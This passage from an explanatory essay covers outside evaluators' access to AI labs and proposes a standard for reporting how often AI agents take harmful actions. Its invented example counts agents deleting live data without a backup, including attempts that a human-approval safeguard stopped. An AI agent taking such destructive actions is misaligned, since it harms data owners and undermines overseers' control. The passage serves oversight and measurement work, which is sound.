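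In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the evaluators' access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The evaluators have no access to Slack, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

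METR argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at its public release. Its first such assessment covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Regular assessments would suit a series of models better, because they cover models that are never released and could track the same safeguards over time.

### A standard for reporting the rate

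A useful report would let a reader recalculate the bound and judge whether it applies to their own agent. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | What the developer should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which actions count, and whether attempts count | Deletion of live data without a usable backup, including attempts that a safeguard stopped |
| Exposure | Tasks and hours in which the event could have occurred | 40,000 tasks and 60,000 hours, all with write access |
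| Task mix | The source of the tasks and the share of each kind | A random sample of one firm's software maintenance jobs |
| Detector sensitivity | The share of known failures it catches, and the number tried | 240 of 300 planted deletions |
| Safeguards | What could have stopped the action, and when it was off | A person approves deletions, with a two-hour gap on one day |
| Model version | The exact model, instructions and tools | One fixed version, with no changes during the count |

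If the detector found no events in this example, the upper bound on attempts would be about 3/(0.8 · 40,000), or 1 in 10,700. Allowing for uncertainty about the detector raises the bound to just under 1 in 10,000. The developer should also report its rule for deciding when to stop testing and how many different tasks the runs included, because repeating a task provides less evidence than running a new one.

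Each item prevents a misunderstanding. According to ITPro, California's attorney general cites 80 incidents in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but readers can't calculate a rate from them without the exposure. If the task mix is missing, readers could mistake a bound from short maintenance jobs for evidence about week-long projects. A reader who doesn't know about the approval step might take a rate of harm for a rate of attempts and then remove the step.

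Precursors and near-misses should be counted separately and reported with the assumed value of c and the evidence for it. If records were stored so that nobody could alter them, as OpenAI suggests, an outside evaluator could recount the events and confirm the totals without publishing any customer's data. There would then be less reason to withhold the totals as confidential.

When the developer changes the model, the count of exposure restarts at zero. The report should keep the old count on a separate line, along with the changes to training, tools and permissions, so that readers can judge how likely it is that the new model is no worse than the old one.
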